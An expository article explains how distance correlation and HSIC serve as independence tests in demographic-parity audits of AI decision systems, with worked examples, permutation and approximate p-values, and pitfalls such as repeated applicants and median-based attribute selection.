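# Distance correlation and HSIC as independence tests in fairness audits of AI decisions

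## What an independence test asks of an AI decision system

Distance correlation and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measure how strongly two variables depend on each other. Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. The ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero even when two variables are strongly dependent, and the statistician Gábor Székely introduced distance correlation in 2005 to fix this. Its population value, the value it would take with unlimited data, is zero only when the variables are independent. HSIC has the same property for a suitable choice of kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are.

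Researchers have used both statistics to study the fairness of AI systems. Employers, lenders and courts use such systems to help make decisions about people, and an auditor may want to know whether the output depends on a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not affect the decisions. Under some audit methods, a system is certified as fair when a test finds no disparity. The value of that certificate depends on how often a system with a real disparity would pass.

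### Demographic parity as independence

The raw material of an audit is a table with one row per person. One column holds the system's output, which may be a yes/no decision, a score or a place in a ranking, and another column holds the protected attribute. The admissions example in Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page for developers, has 100 candidates:

| | Majority group | Minority group | All |
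|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model accepts 20% of the candidates in each group, so knowing a candidate's group does not change the chance of admission. Two variables are independent if the probability of every combination of their values equals the product of the separate probabilities. Here 80 of the 100 candidates belong to the majority and the model accepts 20 candidates in total. The product is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, which matches the 16 majority candidates accepted. If the model had accepted 18 majority candidates and 2 minority candidates, the acceptance rates would have been 22.5% and 10%, and the decision would not have been independent of group.

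Demographic parity is the requirement that the output be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes/no decision Ŷ and an attribute S with two values, Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, writes it as an equality of selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking as other names for the criterion, and shows that it is equivalent to requiring each group's share of the accepted to match its share of the population. In the table, the majority makes up 80 of the 100 candidates and 16 of the 20 accepted, which is 80% in both cases.

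Auditors usually report a departure from parity as a disparity, the difference between two groups' selection rates in percentage points, or as a disparate impact ratio, one group's rate divided by the other's. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses the ratio and gives 0.8 as the minimum that norms and regulations often set. For yes/no decisions, a ratio of exactly 1 means that the decision is independent of group membership.

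Independence is harder to establish for scores, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 60, while half of the other group score 30 and half score 90. Both groups average 60, but a cut-off of 80 admits half of the second group and nobody from the first. Charpentier calls equality of averages a "weak" form of demographic fairness. The "strong" form, which is equivalent to independence, requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group.

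*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness in rankings by comparing people in pairs. If the attribute is age, a ranking counts as fair under this definition when the older person in a randomly chosen pair is equally likely to rank above or below the younger. This condition is also weaker than independence.

A common objection to demographic parity, one of several fairness criteria, is that it ignores the outcome the system is meant to predict. Charpentier imagines two groups in which 25% and 75% of people have that outcome. A perfect predictor would select at those rates and so violate parity. Equalized odds, a rival criterion, compares only people with the same actual outcome. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, criticizes the arguments against demographic parity, so the dispute is open. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, describes the criterion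 as "very loosely inspired" by the concepts of indirect discrimination in EU law and disparate impact in US labour law, and warns that meeting it does not imply legal compliance. Conversely, dependence between decisions and a protected attribute does not by itself show unlawful discrimination, since legitimate factors may account for it.

### Zero correlation without independence

The obvious check for dependence is a correlation. Suppose a hypothetical lender's applicants fall into four equally large age bands, and its system gives everyone in a band the same score. The youngest and oldest bands get the lowest scores.

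| Age | Score | Age minus average (40) | Score minus average (60) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | −15 | −10 | +150 |
| 35 | 70 | −5 | +10 | −50 |
| 45 | 70 | +5 | +10 | +50 |
| 55 | 50 | +15 | −10 | −150 |

Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the average of the products in the last column, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The products sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. Yet an applicant's age determines the score exactly. With a cut-off of 60, the lender rejects every applicant aged 25 or 55 and accepts all the rest. The correlation misses this dependence because it measures only how well a sloping straight line fits, and the rise between 25 and 35 cancels the fall between 45 and 55. Dividing the applicants at age 40, the kind of threshold that *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* gives as an example, also misses it, because one age band on each side clears the cut-off and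 both halves have an acceptance rate of 50%.

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) gives the textbook example of the problem, in which a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has zero correlation with its own square. Rank correlations such as Kendall's, which compare only the order of the values, do not solve it. They detect monotone relationships, which only rise or only fall, and Kendall's coefficient for the four age bands is also zero. Ferrara and colleagues still build their fairness measure on Kendall's coefficient, and they acknowledge that it can rate a ranking as perfectly fair when the oldest and youngest people are in the middle and the middle-aged are at the two ends. They also acknowledge that distance correlation and HSIC capture such patterns, but their algorithm swaps neighbours in the ranking and needs a measure that adds up pair by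 pair, which those two do not.

This weakness matters more in fairness work than in many other applications, because some researchers use the correlation as a target during training. If developers adjust a model until its output no longer correlates with the protected attribute, the output can still depend on the attribute in a nonlinear way. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) raises this concern about earlier work that removed the Pearson correlation between a sensitive attribute and a classifier's decision boundary. An omnibus test is appealing because it is meant to detect any departure from independence, given enough data.

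Maximal correlation, which *Rényi Fair Inference* adopts, is the largest Pearson correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce, and it is zero only under independence. In the lender's case, replacing age by its squared distance from 40 changes the correlation from 0 to −1, and reversing the sign makes it 1. Nobody can search through all possible transformations, so practical approximations may be some way off the true value, as Huang and Liu (2024) point out in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*. They add that methods based on mutual information, another measure of dependence, tend to rely on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. They prefer distance covariance, the unscaled version of distance correlation, because an analyst can compute it directly from a sample and because it works with continuous attributes and with several attributes at once. They use it as a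 penalty during training, but an auditor can also use it as a test statistic.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes another method, the classifier two-sample test. In general, an auditor trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's outputs. If the second model does reliably better than chance, the outputs contain information about the group.

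When the decision and the attribute each have only two values, any dependence between them appears as a gap between the two selection rates, so zero correlation implies independence. An omnibus test has an advantage over correlation only when the audit involves scores, rankings, ages or attributes with three or more categories.

### Testing a sample of decisions

An auditor sees only a sample of a system's decisions, not its true selection rates, and chance alone will make the rates of two groups differ somewhat in any sample. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 yes/no decisions, 500 for each of two groups, from a system that would select 50% of one group and 45% of the other over an unlimited number of similar applicants. The true disparity is 5 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.90. On average, a sample of this size will contain 250 and 225 favourable decisions, but it might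 easily contain 240 and 238, or 262 and 211.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that decision and group are independent. The auditor computes a test statistic that grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis, and converts it into a p-value. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define the p-value as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A small p-value means the data would be unusual under independence. The auditor rejects independence if the p-value falls below a cut-off called the significance level. The auditor must set this cut-off, usually 0.05, in advance.

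If the sample turns out exactly as expected, with 250 and 225 favourable decisions, the standard comparison of two rates gives a p-value of about 0.11. This means that if the system had the same selection rate for both groups, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would still appear in about one audit in nine. The auditor therefore does not reject independence, even though the disparity is real.

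An audit that misses a real disparity makes a Type II error. A Type I error is a false alarm, in which the auditor rejects independence when it holds. The significance level caps the long-run rate of false alarms, so at 0.05 about one in twenty audits of systems where independence holds will report a disparity. The rate of missed disparities depends on power, the probability that the test rejects independence when a given disparity is present. A test with 80% power against a 10-point gap misses such a gap in 20% of audits. A power figure is meaningful only for a stated disparity and sample size.

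With a fixed sample, a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right balance depends on the purpose of the audit, so one calibration is unlikely to be best for both formal findings of violation and early screening. A formal finding can be expensive for the organisation it names, so the auditor should require strong evidence. In early screening, a missed disparity may do more harm than an extra warning.

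Effect size is how far the decisions depart from independence, as distinct from how strong the evidence of that departure is. In this audit, the effect size is the 5-point gap. It can also be measured by the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, which is 0.05 here. A p-value depends on both effect size and sample size. With 10,000 decisions and the same two observed rates, it would drop below one in a million, but the gap would still be 5 points. Even a trivial gap can be unmistakable in a very large sample, and a small sample can fail to reveal a serious one. For this reason, Tang and colleagues separate statistically detectable disparities from unacceptable ones. They ask the auditor to set a tolerance beforehand, which is the largest disparity the audit treats as acceptable.

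### If the test finds nothing

Published audit methods conflict on how to interpret the p-value of 0.11 for the 1,000 decisions. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, which shares three of its four authors with the tolerance-based paper, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) take zero disparity as the null hypothesis and issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the p-value is at or above the significance level. This is equivalent to issuing it whenever the confidence interval contains zero, because a 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For the 1,000 decisions, the interval runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, which includes zero, so the system receives the certificate under this rule.

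The interval also includes a gap of 11 points. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing companies' prices, instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which passes only if the whole interval falls within the tolerance band. With a tolerance of 5 points in either direction, the same 1,000 decisions would not pass.

According to Greenland and colleagues, a p-value above 0.05 means only that independence is one of many hypotheses compatible with the data. The most compatible hypothesis here is a gap of 5 points, the gap in the sample. A large p-value also doesn't show that the test's assumptions hold. It can result from how someone selected the records, which is a real possibility when the company under audit supplies the data, as in the set-up of *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*.

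Readers of audit reports are likely to misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In other studies in the review, between 33% and 60% of trained participants correctly answered questions about a non-significant finding.

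A pass is stronger evidence against the disparities that matter if the test has high power to detect them, because a system with such a disparity would then usually fail. But Greenland and colleagues warn against using power to judge what the observed data show. A test with 90% power against a disparity can return a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 even when the data fit that disparity better than independence.

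## Computing distance correlation and HSIC from decision records

Distance correlation measures whether pairs of people who are far apart on the protected attribute also tend to be far apart on the system's output, after adjusting for how far each person is from everyone else. HSIC follows the same steps with similarities in place of distances. Both use only two columns of the audit table and don't require a model of how the system reaches its decisions.

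### Distance correlation for four applicants

Four applicants to the hypothetical lender in the previous section, one from each age band, are aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 and have scores of 50, 70, 70 and 50. The ordinary correlation between their ages and scores is zero.

The calculation starts with the distance between each pair of people, once for age and once for score. Four people make 16 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. The applicants aged 25 and 55 are 30 years apart in age and 0 points apart in score.

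Double centring then adjusts each distance. It subtracts the average distance of each of the two people from the whole group, and adds back the average over all pairs:

A_ij = a_ij − ā_i − ā_j + ā

Here a_ij is the distance between people i and j, ā_i is person i's average distance, and ā is the overall average. The applicants aged 25 and 55 each have an average age distance of 15 years, and the overall average is 12.5, so their centred age distance is 30 − 15 − 15 + 12.5 = 12.5. Centring the score distances in the same way gives B_ij. The last column of the table shows the product of the two centred distances.

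| Pair (by age) | Number of ordered pairs | Age distance | Centred | Score distance | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or 55 with self | 2 | 0 | −17.5 | 0 | −10 | +175 |
| 35 or 45 with self | 2 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 | −10 | +75 |
| 25–35, 45–55 | 4 | 10 | −2.5 | 20 | +10 | −25 |
| 35–45 | 2 | 10 | +2.5 | 0 | −10 | −25 |
| 25–45, 35–55 | 4 | 20 | +7.5 | 20 | +10 | +75 |
| 25–55 | 2 | 30 | +12.5 | 0 | −10 | −125 |

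Over all 16 pairs the products add up to 400, and their average is 25. This average is the squared distance covariance, dCov². Its size depends on the units of measurement, so the final step divides it by the values that the same procedure gives for age paired with age (81.25) and score paired with score (100):

dCor² = dCov²(X, Y) / √(dCov²(X, X) × dCov²(Y, Y)) = 25 / √(81.25 × 100) ≈ 0.28

Distance correlation is the square root, about 0.53. Measuring age in months instead of years would not change it.

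Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov proved in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances* (2007) that the population distance correlation is zero only under independence. Their proof uses characteristic functions, transforms that completely determine a probability distribution. The squared distance covariance is a weighted total of squared differences between the two variables' joint characteristic function and the product of their separate ones. This total is zero only if every difference is zero, which means the variables are independent. The result requires both variables to have finite averages, which ages and bounded scores always have.

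Double centring is essential to this property. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, give a two-by-two table that could come from an audit of 40 people, in which a system accepts 5 of the 15 people in one group and 11 of the 25 in the other. The acceptance rates are 33% and 44%, yet the covariance between the two sets of raw distances is exactly zero and becomes positive only after double centring.

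### HSIC and its equivalence to distance covariance

HSIC starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. The most popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, which scores two values x and x′ as exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²). The score is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows, more slowly when the bandwidth σ is larger. With a bandwidth of 10 years, two applicants score 0.61 if their ages are 10 years apart, 0.14 at 20 years and 0.01 at 30.

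As with distance correlation, the auditor then double-centres the tables of age and score similarities, multiplies them pair by pair and averages the products. For the four applicants, with a bandwidth of 10 for both age and score, HSIC is about 0.061. This value has no natural scale, but applying the division used for distance correlation gives 0.41, or 0.64 after taking the square root. Unlike distance correlation, HSIC with a fixed Gaussian bandwidth changes if the auditor records age in months instead of years. The bandwidth also affects what the test can detect, which a later section covers.

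Statisticians developed distance covariance and machine-learning researchers developed HSIC at about the same time, and for some years neither group could say exactly how the two were related. *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels* recounts that in 2009 researchers on both sides doubted that kernel measures were a formal extension of distance covariance. *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels* (2012) then showed that they are. Edelmann and Goeman (2022), in *A Regression Perspective on Generalized Distance Covariance and the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion*, state the result in a slightly more general form. Every kernel k defines a distance:

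ρ(x, x′) = ½ [k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)]

HSIC with that kernel equals the squared distance covariance computed with ρ in place of the ordinary distance. This is because double centring removes any term in ρ that depends on only one of the two people, leaving the centred kernel with its sign reversed. The two minus signs cancel when the auditor multiplies the attribute's table by the output's. The conversion also works from distances to kernels for a broad class of distances, including the ordinary one.

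In practice, the two statistics therefore differ in how they measure distance. Under distance correlation, a 30-year age difference counts three times as much as a 10-year difference. Under HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, the same two differences become distances of 0.99 and 0.39, and all differences above about 30 years count as equal. The two tests are one kind of test with two settings, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods.

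Edelmann and Goeman also give a formula that makes HSIC easier to interpret. Most common kernels correspond to a list of features, which are transformations of the original variable. HSIC is the sum of the squared ordinary covariances between every feature of the attribute and every feature of the output:

HSIC(X, Y) = Σ_l Σ_m Cov²(φ_l(X), ψ_m(Y))

The linear kernel multiplies two values of a numerical variable, so its only feature is the variable itself. With that kernel, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance and misses any dependence that leaves the covariance at zero. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and some of them can detect patterns that covariance misses.

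For distance covariance, when both variables run from 0 to 1, the features are the variable itself and a series of sine waves, sin(πx), sin(2πx), and so on. Each successive wave oscillates faster and has a smaller weight. In the lender's case, with age and score both rescaled to that range, the ordinary covariance term is zero. The wave sin(πx) rises from the youngest applicant to the middle of the age range and falls again to the oldest, as the scores do, and its covariance with the score accounts for about 91% of the squared distance covariance. If a lender's scores went up and down many times across the age range, the dependence would appear in the faster waves, which have small weights.

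### Yes/no decisions and two groups

Many audits involve a yes/no decision and two groups. Distance correlation then equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient, so auditors only need to calculate phi.

Write p for the share of people in the first group, q for the share of favourable decisions and r for the share of people who are in the first group and receive a favourable decision. Under independence r would equal pq. Let δ = r − pq be the departure from independence. The totals for each group and each decision are fixed, so if one cell of the two-by-two table is δ too high, its two neighbours are δ too low and the opposite cell is δ too high. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that for two variables coded 0 and 1, the squared distance covariance is the sum of the four squared departures:

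dCov² = δ² + δ² + δ² + δ² = 4δ²

Pairing the group variable with itself gives a departure of p − p² = p(1 − p), and pairing the decision with itself gives q(1 − q). The normalised value is then

dCor² = 4δ² / √(4[p(1 − p)]² × 4[q(1 − q)]²) = δ² / [p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the square of the phi coefficient. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation methods for different variable types, proves that phi equals the Pearson correlation of two columns of zeros and ones. So for such columns, distance correlation is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation.

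The running example has 1,000 decisions. In one group, 250 of 500 people received a favourable decision, and in the other, 225 of 500 did. Here p = 0.5, q = 0.475 and r = 0.25, so δ = 0.25 − 0.2375 = 0.0125. The squared distance covariance is 0.000625, the squared distance correlation is 0.0025, and the distance correlation is 0.05. The usual chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table is the number of records times phi squared, which here is about 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.11. The comparison of the two selection rates gave the same p-value.

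HSIC also reduces to a multiple of δ² when both variables are binary. A variable with two values has only one non-zero distance, whatever the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, that distance is c = 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), and HSIC equals 4δ² times the product of the two variables' values of c. Changing the bandwidth σ changes only these constants.

A permutation test compares the observed statistic with its values after repeated shuffling of the decisions. Shuffling does not change the size of each group or the number of favourable decisions. With those totals fixed, distance correlation, HSIC, the chi-squared statistic and the absolute gap in selection rates all increase with the size of δ. They therefore rank every possible shuffled dataset in the same order, and give identical p-values when the same shuffles are used.

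For two groups and a yes/no decision, the omnibus property of distance correlation and HSIC adds nothing to a chi-squared test. The three tests are equivalent, so a report that a system passed all three is evidence of passing only one. With three or more groups, the tests are no longer equivalent because they weight the groups differently. The next section covers that case.

### Squared values in papers and software

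A published "distance correlation" may be either the squared quantity or its square root. Székely and colleagues define it as the square root. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw omit the root, as do Shen, Panda and Vogelstein (2019) in *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation*. In R, the function dcor2d in the energy package returns the squared value, while dcor in the dccpp package returns the root.

Using the squared distance correlation instead of its root does not affect a permutation p-value, because squaring positive numbers does not change their order. It does greatly change the effect size. With two equal groups and an overall selection rate of 50%, the root equals the gap in selection rates. A reported value of 0.10 therefore means a gap of 10 percentage points if it is the root, and about 32 points if it is the square. If auditors treated any value below 0.10 as negligible and their software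 reported the square, they would clear a system that selects 65% of one group and 35% of the other.

Some programs also correct for bias. The basic sample statistic is never negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when the variables are independent. With two groups, chance alone produces an average distance correlation of about 0.025 for 1,000 yes/no decisions and about 0.08 for 100. The corrected version changes the denominators so that the average under independence is zero, and individual values can therefore be negative. Edelmann and Goeman recommend this version for measuring the strength of dependence.

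An auditor can check which version of distance correlation a program uses by entering the 1,000 decisions of the running example as zeros and ones. The output will be about 0.05 for the root, 0.0025 for the square and 0.0015 for the bias-corrected square.

### Obtaining a p-value by permutation

A table of critical values for distance correlation or HSIC cannot exist in general, because the distribution of either statistic under independence depends on how the ages, scores or other variables are distributed. Permutation avoids the problem by generating the comparison values from the audit data. The auditor keeps the attribute column as it is, shuffles the output column at random and recomputes the statistic. Shuffling breaks any link between the two columns but preserves the values in each. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of values at least as large as the original:

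p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the original ordering as one of the possible orderings, so the p-value is never exactly zero.

A large distance correlation is not evidence of dependence by itself. The four applicants have a distance correlation of 0.53. Their scores can be ordered in 24 ways. The squared distance covariance is 25 in 16 of these orderings, the same as in the original data, and 75 in the other 8. No ordering gives a smaller value than the observed one, so the p-value is 1. The same coefficient from 1,000 applicants spread over the same four age bands would be overwhelming evidence of dependence.

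Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's version of the formula counts only shuffled values strictly larger than the observed one. This rarely matters for continuous scores, where exact ties are uncommon, but yes/no decisions produce many ties. In the running example, the p-value approaches 0.13 if the auditor counts ties and 0.10 if not, compared with 0.11 from the chi-squared test. Leaving out ties makes false alarms more frequent than the significance level allows. For two groups and a yes/no decision, the auditor can skip the shuffling, because the hypergeometric distribution, which Fisher's exact test also uses, gives the probability of every possible table.

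Random shuffling also adds some noise to the p-value. With 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so two runs on the same data can fall on different sides of the cut-off. A company that audits itself could repeat a borderline test until it passes. Using more shuffles makes this harder, and fixing the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance prevents it.

### Faster approximations

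Permutation is slow for large files. A file of n records has n² ordered pairs, and the basic method goes through all of them for each shuffle. With 10,000 records and 1,000 shuffles, this is about 100 billion operations. Several approximations replace the shuffles with a formula.

They all rest on the same theory. When the variables are independent and the sample is large, n times the squared distance covariance behaves like a weighted sum of many independent chi-squared variables. The weights come from the eigenvalues of the two centred tables, which measure how much each table varies in different directions. The most direct approach computes the eigenvalues and simulates the weighted sum. Shen and colleagues report that it has almost the same power as permutation with about 20 or more records, but its running time grows with n³, so it is of little use for large files.

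The gamma approximation avoids computing eigenvalues. It estimates the statistic's mean and variance under independence, then calculates the p-value from a gamma distribution with that mean and variance. In simulations with up to 200 records, Shen and colleagues found that it had almost the same power for HSIC as permutation. Edelmann and Goeman cite evidence that a related method, which also matches the skewness, is much more accurate.

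Shen and colleagues' own method is simpler still. It takes the bias-corrected squared distance correlation C and computes

p = P(χ²₁ ≥ nC + 1)

where χ²₁ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. In the running example, nC + 1 is 1,000 × 0.0015 + 1, or about 2.5, and the p-value is again 0.11. The match is no accident, because Shen and colleagues prove that this formula is exactly right in large samples when both variables have two values. For other variables it is cautious. A test at the 0.05 level has a true false-alarm rate between 0.02 and 0.05, according to their calculations.

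A conservative test raises fewer false alarms against the company under audit but misses more real disparities. This loss of power seems small for ordinary data. In a medical application, Shen and colleagues tested 318 protein fragments for a link with pancreatic cancer. The chi-squared formula flagged 92% of the fragments that the permutation test had flagged and cleared 98% of the rest, in 0.32 seconds instead of 150. Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, simulated independent data from 15 pairs of distributions, with sample sizes from 50 to 10,000. The permutation test's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% throughout. The formula's rate did too for 13 of the pairs, but it fell below 5% for the other two, which involved a distribution with extreme values.

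Shen and colleagues support the formula's validity only for significance levels up to 0.05, so an auditor who screens systems at a looser level such as 0.10, to miss fewer disparities, should use permutation instead. The older distance correlation t-test is a poor substitute because its false-alarm rate can reach 7% when the nominal rate is 5%.

### Large files and cheap permutation

For a single numerical attribute and a single numerical output, faster algorithms compute distance correlation by sorting the values instead of listing all the pairs. A full table of distances for a million people would have a trillion entries. The running time of these algorithms grows with n log n, where n is the number of records, which is only slightly faster than n itself. Shen and colleagues combined such an algorithm with their formula and tested a million pairs of observations in under 10 seconds on a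 standard computer. Sorting works for ordinary distances but not for a Gaussian kernel, so HSIC is usually slower than distance correlation on large files.

Even with fast algorithms, repeated shuffling takes time. Kontemeniotis and colleagues found that, with 50,000 records, a test with 499 permutations took nearly 70 times as long as the chi-squared formula.

Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, reduce the computing time by shuffling blocks of records instead of individual records. For an independence test, their method divides the file into s blocks of equal size and matches each block in the first half with one in the second. It then swaps the outputs of each matched pair with probability one half. Because whole blocks move together, the program can sum the products for each combination of blocks once and compute every shuffled statistic from those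 sums. The time spent on the shuffles therefore depends on the number of blocks, not the number of records.

| Method | How the cost grows | Rough number of operations for 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation with B = 1,000 shuffles | B × n² | 100 billion |
| Simulation from eigenvalues | n³ | 1 trillion |
| Gamma approximation | n² | 100 million |
| Chi-squared formula | n² | 100 million |
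| Chi-squared formula with sorting | n log n | 100,000 |
| Cheap permutation with s = 100 blocks | n² + B × s² | 110 million |

Unlike the approximations, cheap permutation has a false-alarm rate exactly equal to the significance level at any sample size. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also prove that it needs almost the same strength of dependence as the standard version to reach a given power, as long as the number of blocks grows with the sample, however slowly. Very few blocks would still be a bad choice in an audit, because eight blocks make four matched pairs and only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of exchanges, so an ordinary p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. The method then reaches its exact false-alarm rate only by deciding some cases at random, which would be hard to defend in a finding against a company. With 100 blocks, there are enough patterns to avoid this problem.

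Cheap permutation is most useful for HSIC on files of tens of thousands of records, where full permutation is slow but one pass through all pairs of records is still feasible. Audits of yes/no decisions for two groups do not need it at any file size, because the test depends only on the number of yes and no decisions in each group.

### Repeated applicants and records correlated over time

All these methods assume that, if the system's output were independent of the attribute, every ordering of the output column would be as likely as the original. This assumption fails when records are related to one another.

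Repeated applicants are the simplest case. Suppose the 1,000 decisions come from 500 people who each applied twice and received the same answer both times. The second application adds no information, but the test treats it as an independent record. This doubles the chi-squared statistic compared with using one record per person, and raises the false alarm rate at the 0.05 level to about 17%. Shuffling records individually in a permutation test does not correct this, because it separates each person's matching records and so treats all 1,000 decisions as independent.

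Treating duplicated records as independent makes a test more likely to report a disparity and makes the sample look larger than it is. This is a problem even in an audit meant to protect applicants, because an auditor who plans for 1,000 decisions but receives duplicated records from 500 people has less power to detect a real disparity than planned, once the analysis handles the duplicates correctly. The auditor can keep one record for each person, or shuffle the attribute between people while keeping each person's decisions together. If some people applied more often than others, the auditor can shuffle only among people with the same number of applications.

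Correlation over time is harder to notice. A lender may tighten and relax its standards over the year, and the mix of applicants may also drift, for example because advertising targets different age groups. If both columns drift slowly, they can move together for a few months by coincidence. Shuffling destroys the drift, so such coincidences are rarer in the shuffled files than in real ones, and the p-value comes out too small. Shuffling is still valid if only one column drifts, as when the lender's standards change from week to week but applicants arrive in random order with respect to the attribute.

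*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) develops an HSIC test for records correlated over time. It replaces permutation with a wild bootstrap, which generates comparison values by applying random weights to the data. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use the same term for exchanging outputs between matched records, but their guarantees apply only to independent records, so an auditor cannot use the two methods interchangeably.

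Diz-Castro and colleagues assume that the process generating the records stays stable over the period, even though neighbouring records are related. Retraining the system halfway through the audit period violates that assumption. The auditor can then test the periods before and after the change separately, or shuffle outputs only within each period. Hiring data that combine several vacancies need the same treatment. If one vacancy has a high acceptance rate and attracts mostly one group, shuffling across all vacancies mixes the effect of the vacancy with that of the system.

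## Choosing and coding the protected attribute

Every test in the previous section needs a column for the protected attribute. The auditor has to choose the attribute and, if it has more than two values, decide how to code it as numbers. Both choices affect how often a system with a real disparity passes the test.

### Choosing from law or from the data

In most fairness analyses, analysts choose the protected attributes before looking at the data, based on anti-discrimination law or an ethical judgement about which differences between people should not matter. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, object that this choice is subjective and ignores the case at hand. Outcomes in a particular data set may differ by race but not by sex, and a physically demanding job may require abilities that would be irrelevant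 elsewhere.

One proposed method chooses the protected attribute from the data. It measures how strongly each feature depends on the outcome that a model will learn to predict, which doesn't require a trained model, and treats a candidate attribute as sensitive only if the dependence is high enough.

The measure is a normalised form of HSIC called NOCCO (normalised cross-covariance operator):

NOCCO(x, y) = tr(R_x R_y), where R_x = K̃_x (K̃_x + nκI)⁻¹

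K̃_x is the double-centred table of similarities for x, I is the identity matrix, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and κ is a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. R_x keeps the directions in which K̃_x varies but rescales all the substantial ones to a size close to 1. NOCCO therefore measures how much the attribute's directions overlap with the outcome's. It ranges from 0 to 1 when the outcome has two values.

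An attribute with three or more categories gets one yes/no column per category, and its score is the highest score among those columns. The cut-off is the median score of all the features in the data set. Pelegrina and colleagues applied this rule to four data sets that fairness researchers often use:

| Data set | People | Outcome | Features | Median NOCCO | Usual attributes above the cut-off | Usual attributes below it |
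|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income over $50,000 | 12 | 0.0642 | None | Age, sex, race |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Reoffending | 8 | 0.0390 | Race, age | Sex |
| Law school | 23,726 | Passing the bar exam | 11 | 0.0635 | Race | Sex |
| Taiwan credit | Not stated | Default on payments | 23 | 0.2789 | None | Sex, education, marriage |

They then trained a random forest, a standard prediction model, on each data set and compared its error rates and accuracy between groups. The differences were larger for features with higher NOCCO scores. They conclude that several commonly used attributes need not count as sensitive in these data sets, and that there is no reason to prohibit models from using them.

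### How large a gap the median cut-off allows

For a yes/no attribute and a yes/no outcome, each centred table varies in only one direction, so NOCCO is roughly the square of the phi coefficient. The Adult cut-off of 0.0642 therefore requires a phi of about 0.25. If a file contains two men for every woman, and 32% of the men and 12% of the women earn more than $50,000, phi is about 0.22 and its square is about 0.047. Sex then falls below the cut-off even though men are nearly three times as likely to have the higher income. If these were selection rates, their ratio would be 0.38, far below the usual minimum of 0.8.

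The cut-off also depends on which other features are in the file. In the Taiwanese data, 18 of the 23 features describe bills, payments and repayment status, which predict default. They raise the median to 0.2789, which corresponds to a phi of 0.53. With two equal groups and an overall rate of 50%, an attribute would need a gap of 53 percentage points between the groups to reach it. Adding twelve columns of coin tosses to the Adult file would instead lower the median below the weakest of the original twelve features. Sex and race would then both be classed as sensitive, even though their association with income had not changed.

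Auditors can use a median to rank features within one file, but not to show that a disparity is small enough to ignore. Unlike a median, a percentage-point tolerance set in advance does not change when someone adds or removes a column.

The comparison with the random forest supports the ranking more than the cut-off. It covers false positive rates, true positive rates and accuracy, but not selection rates, which demographic parity compares. NOCCO also measures how strongly the historical outcomes depend on the attribute, whereas an audit examines the system's decisions. A lender's system could depend on sex more strongly than past defaults do, for instance if its developers trained it on other data.

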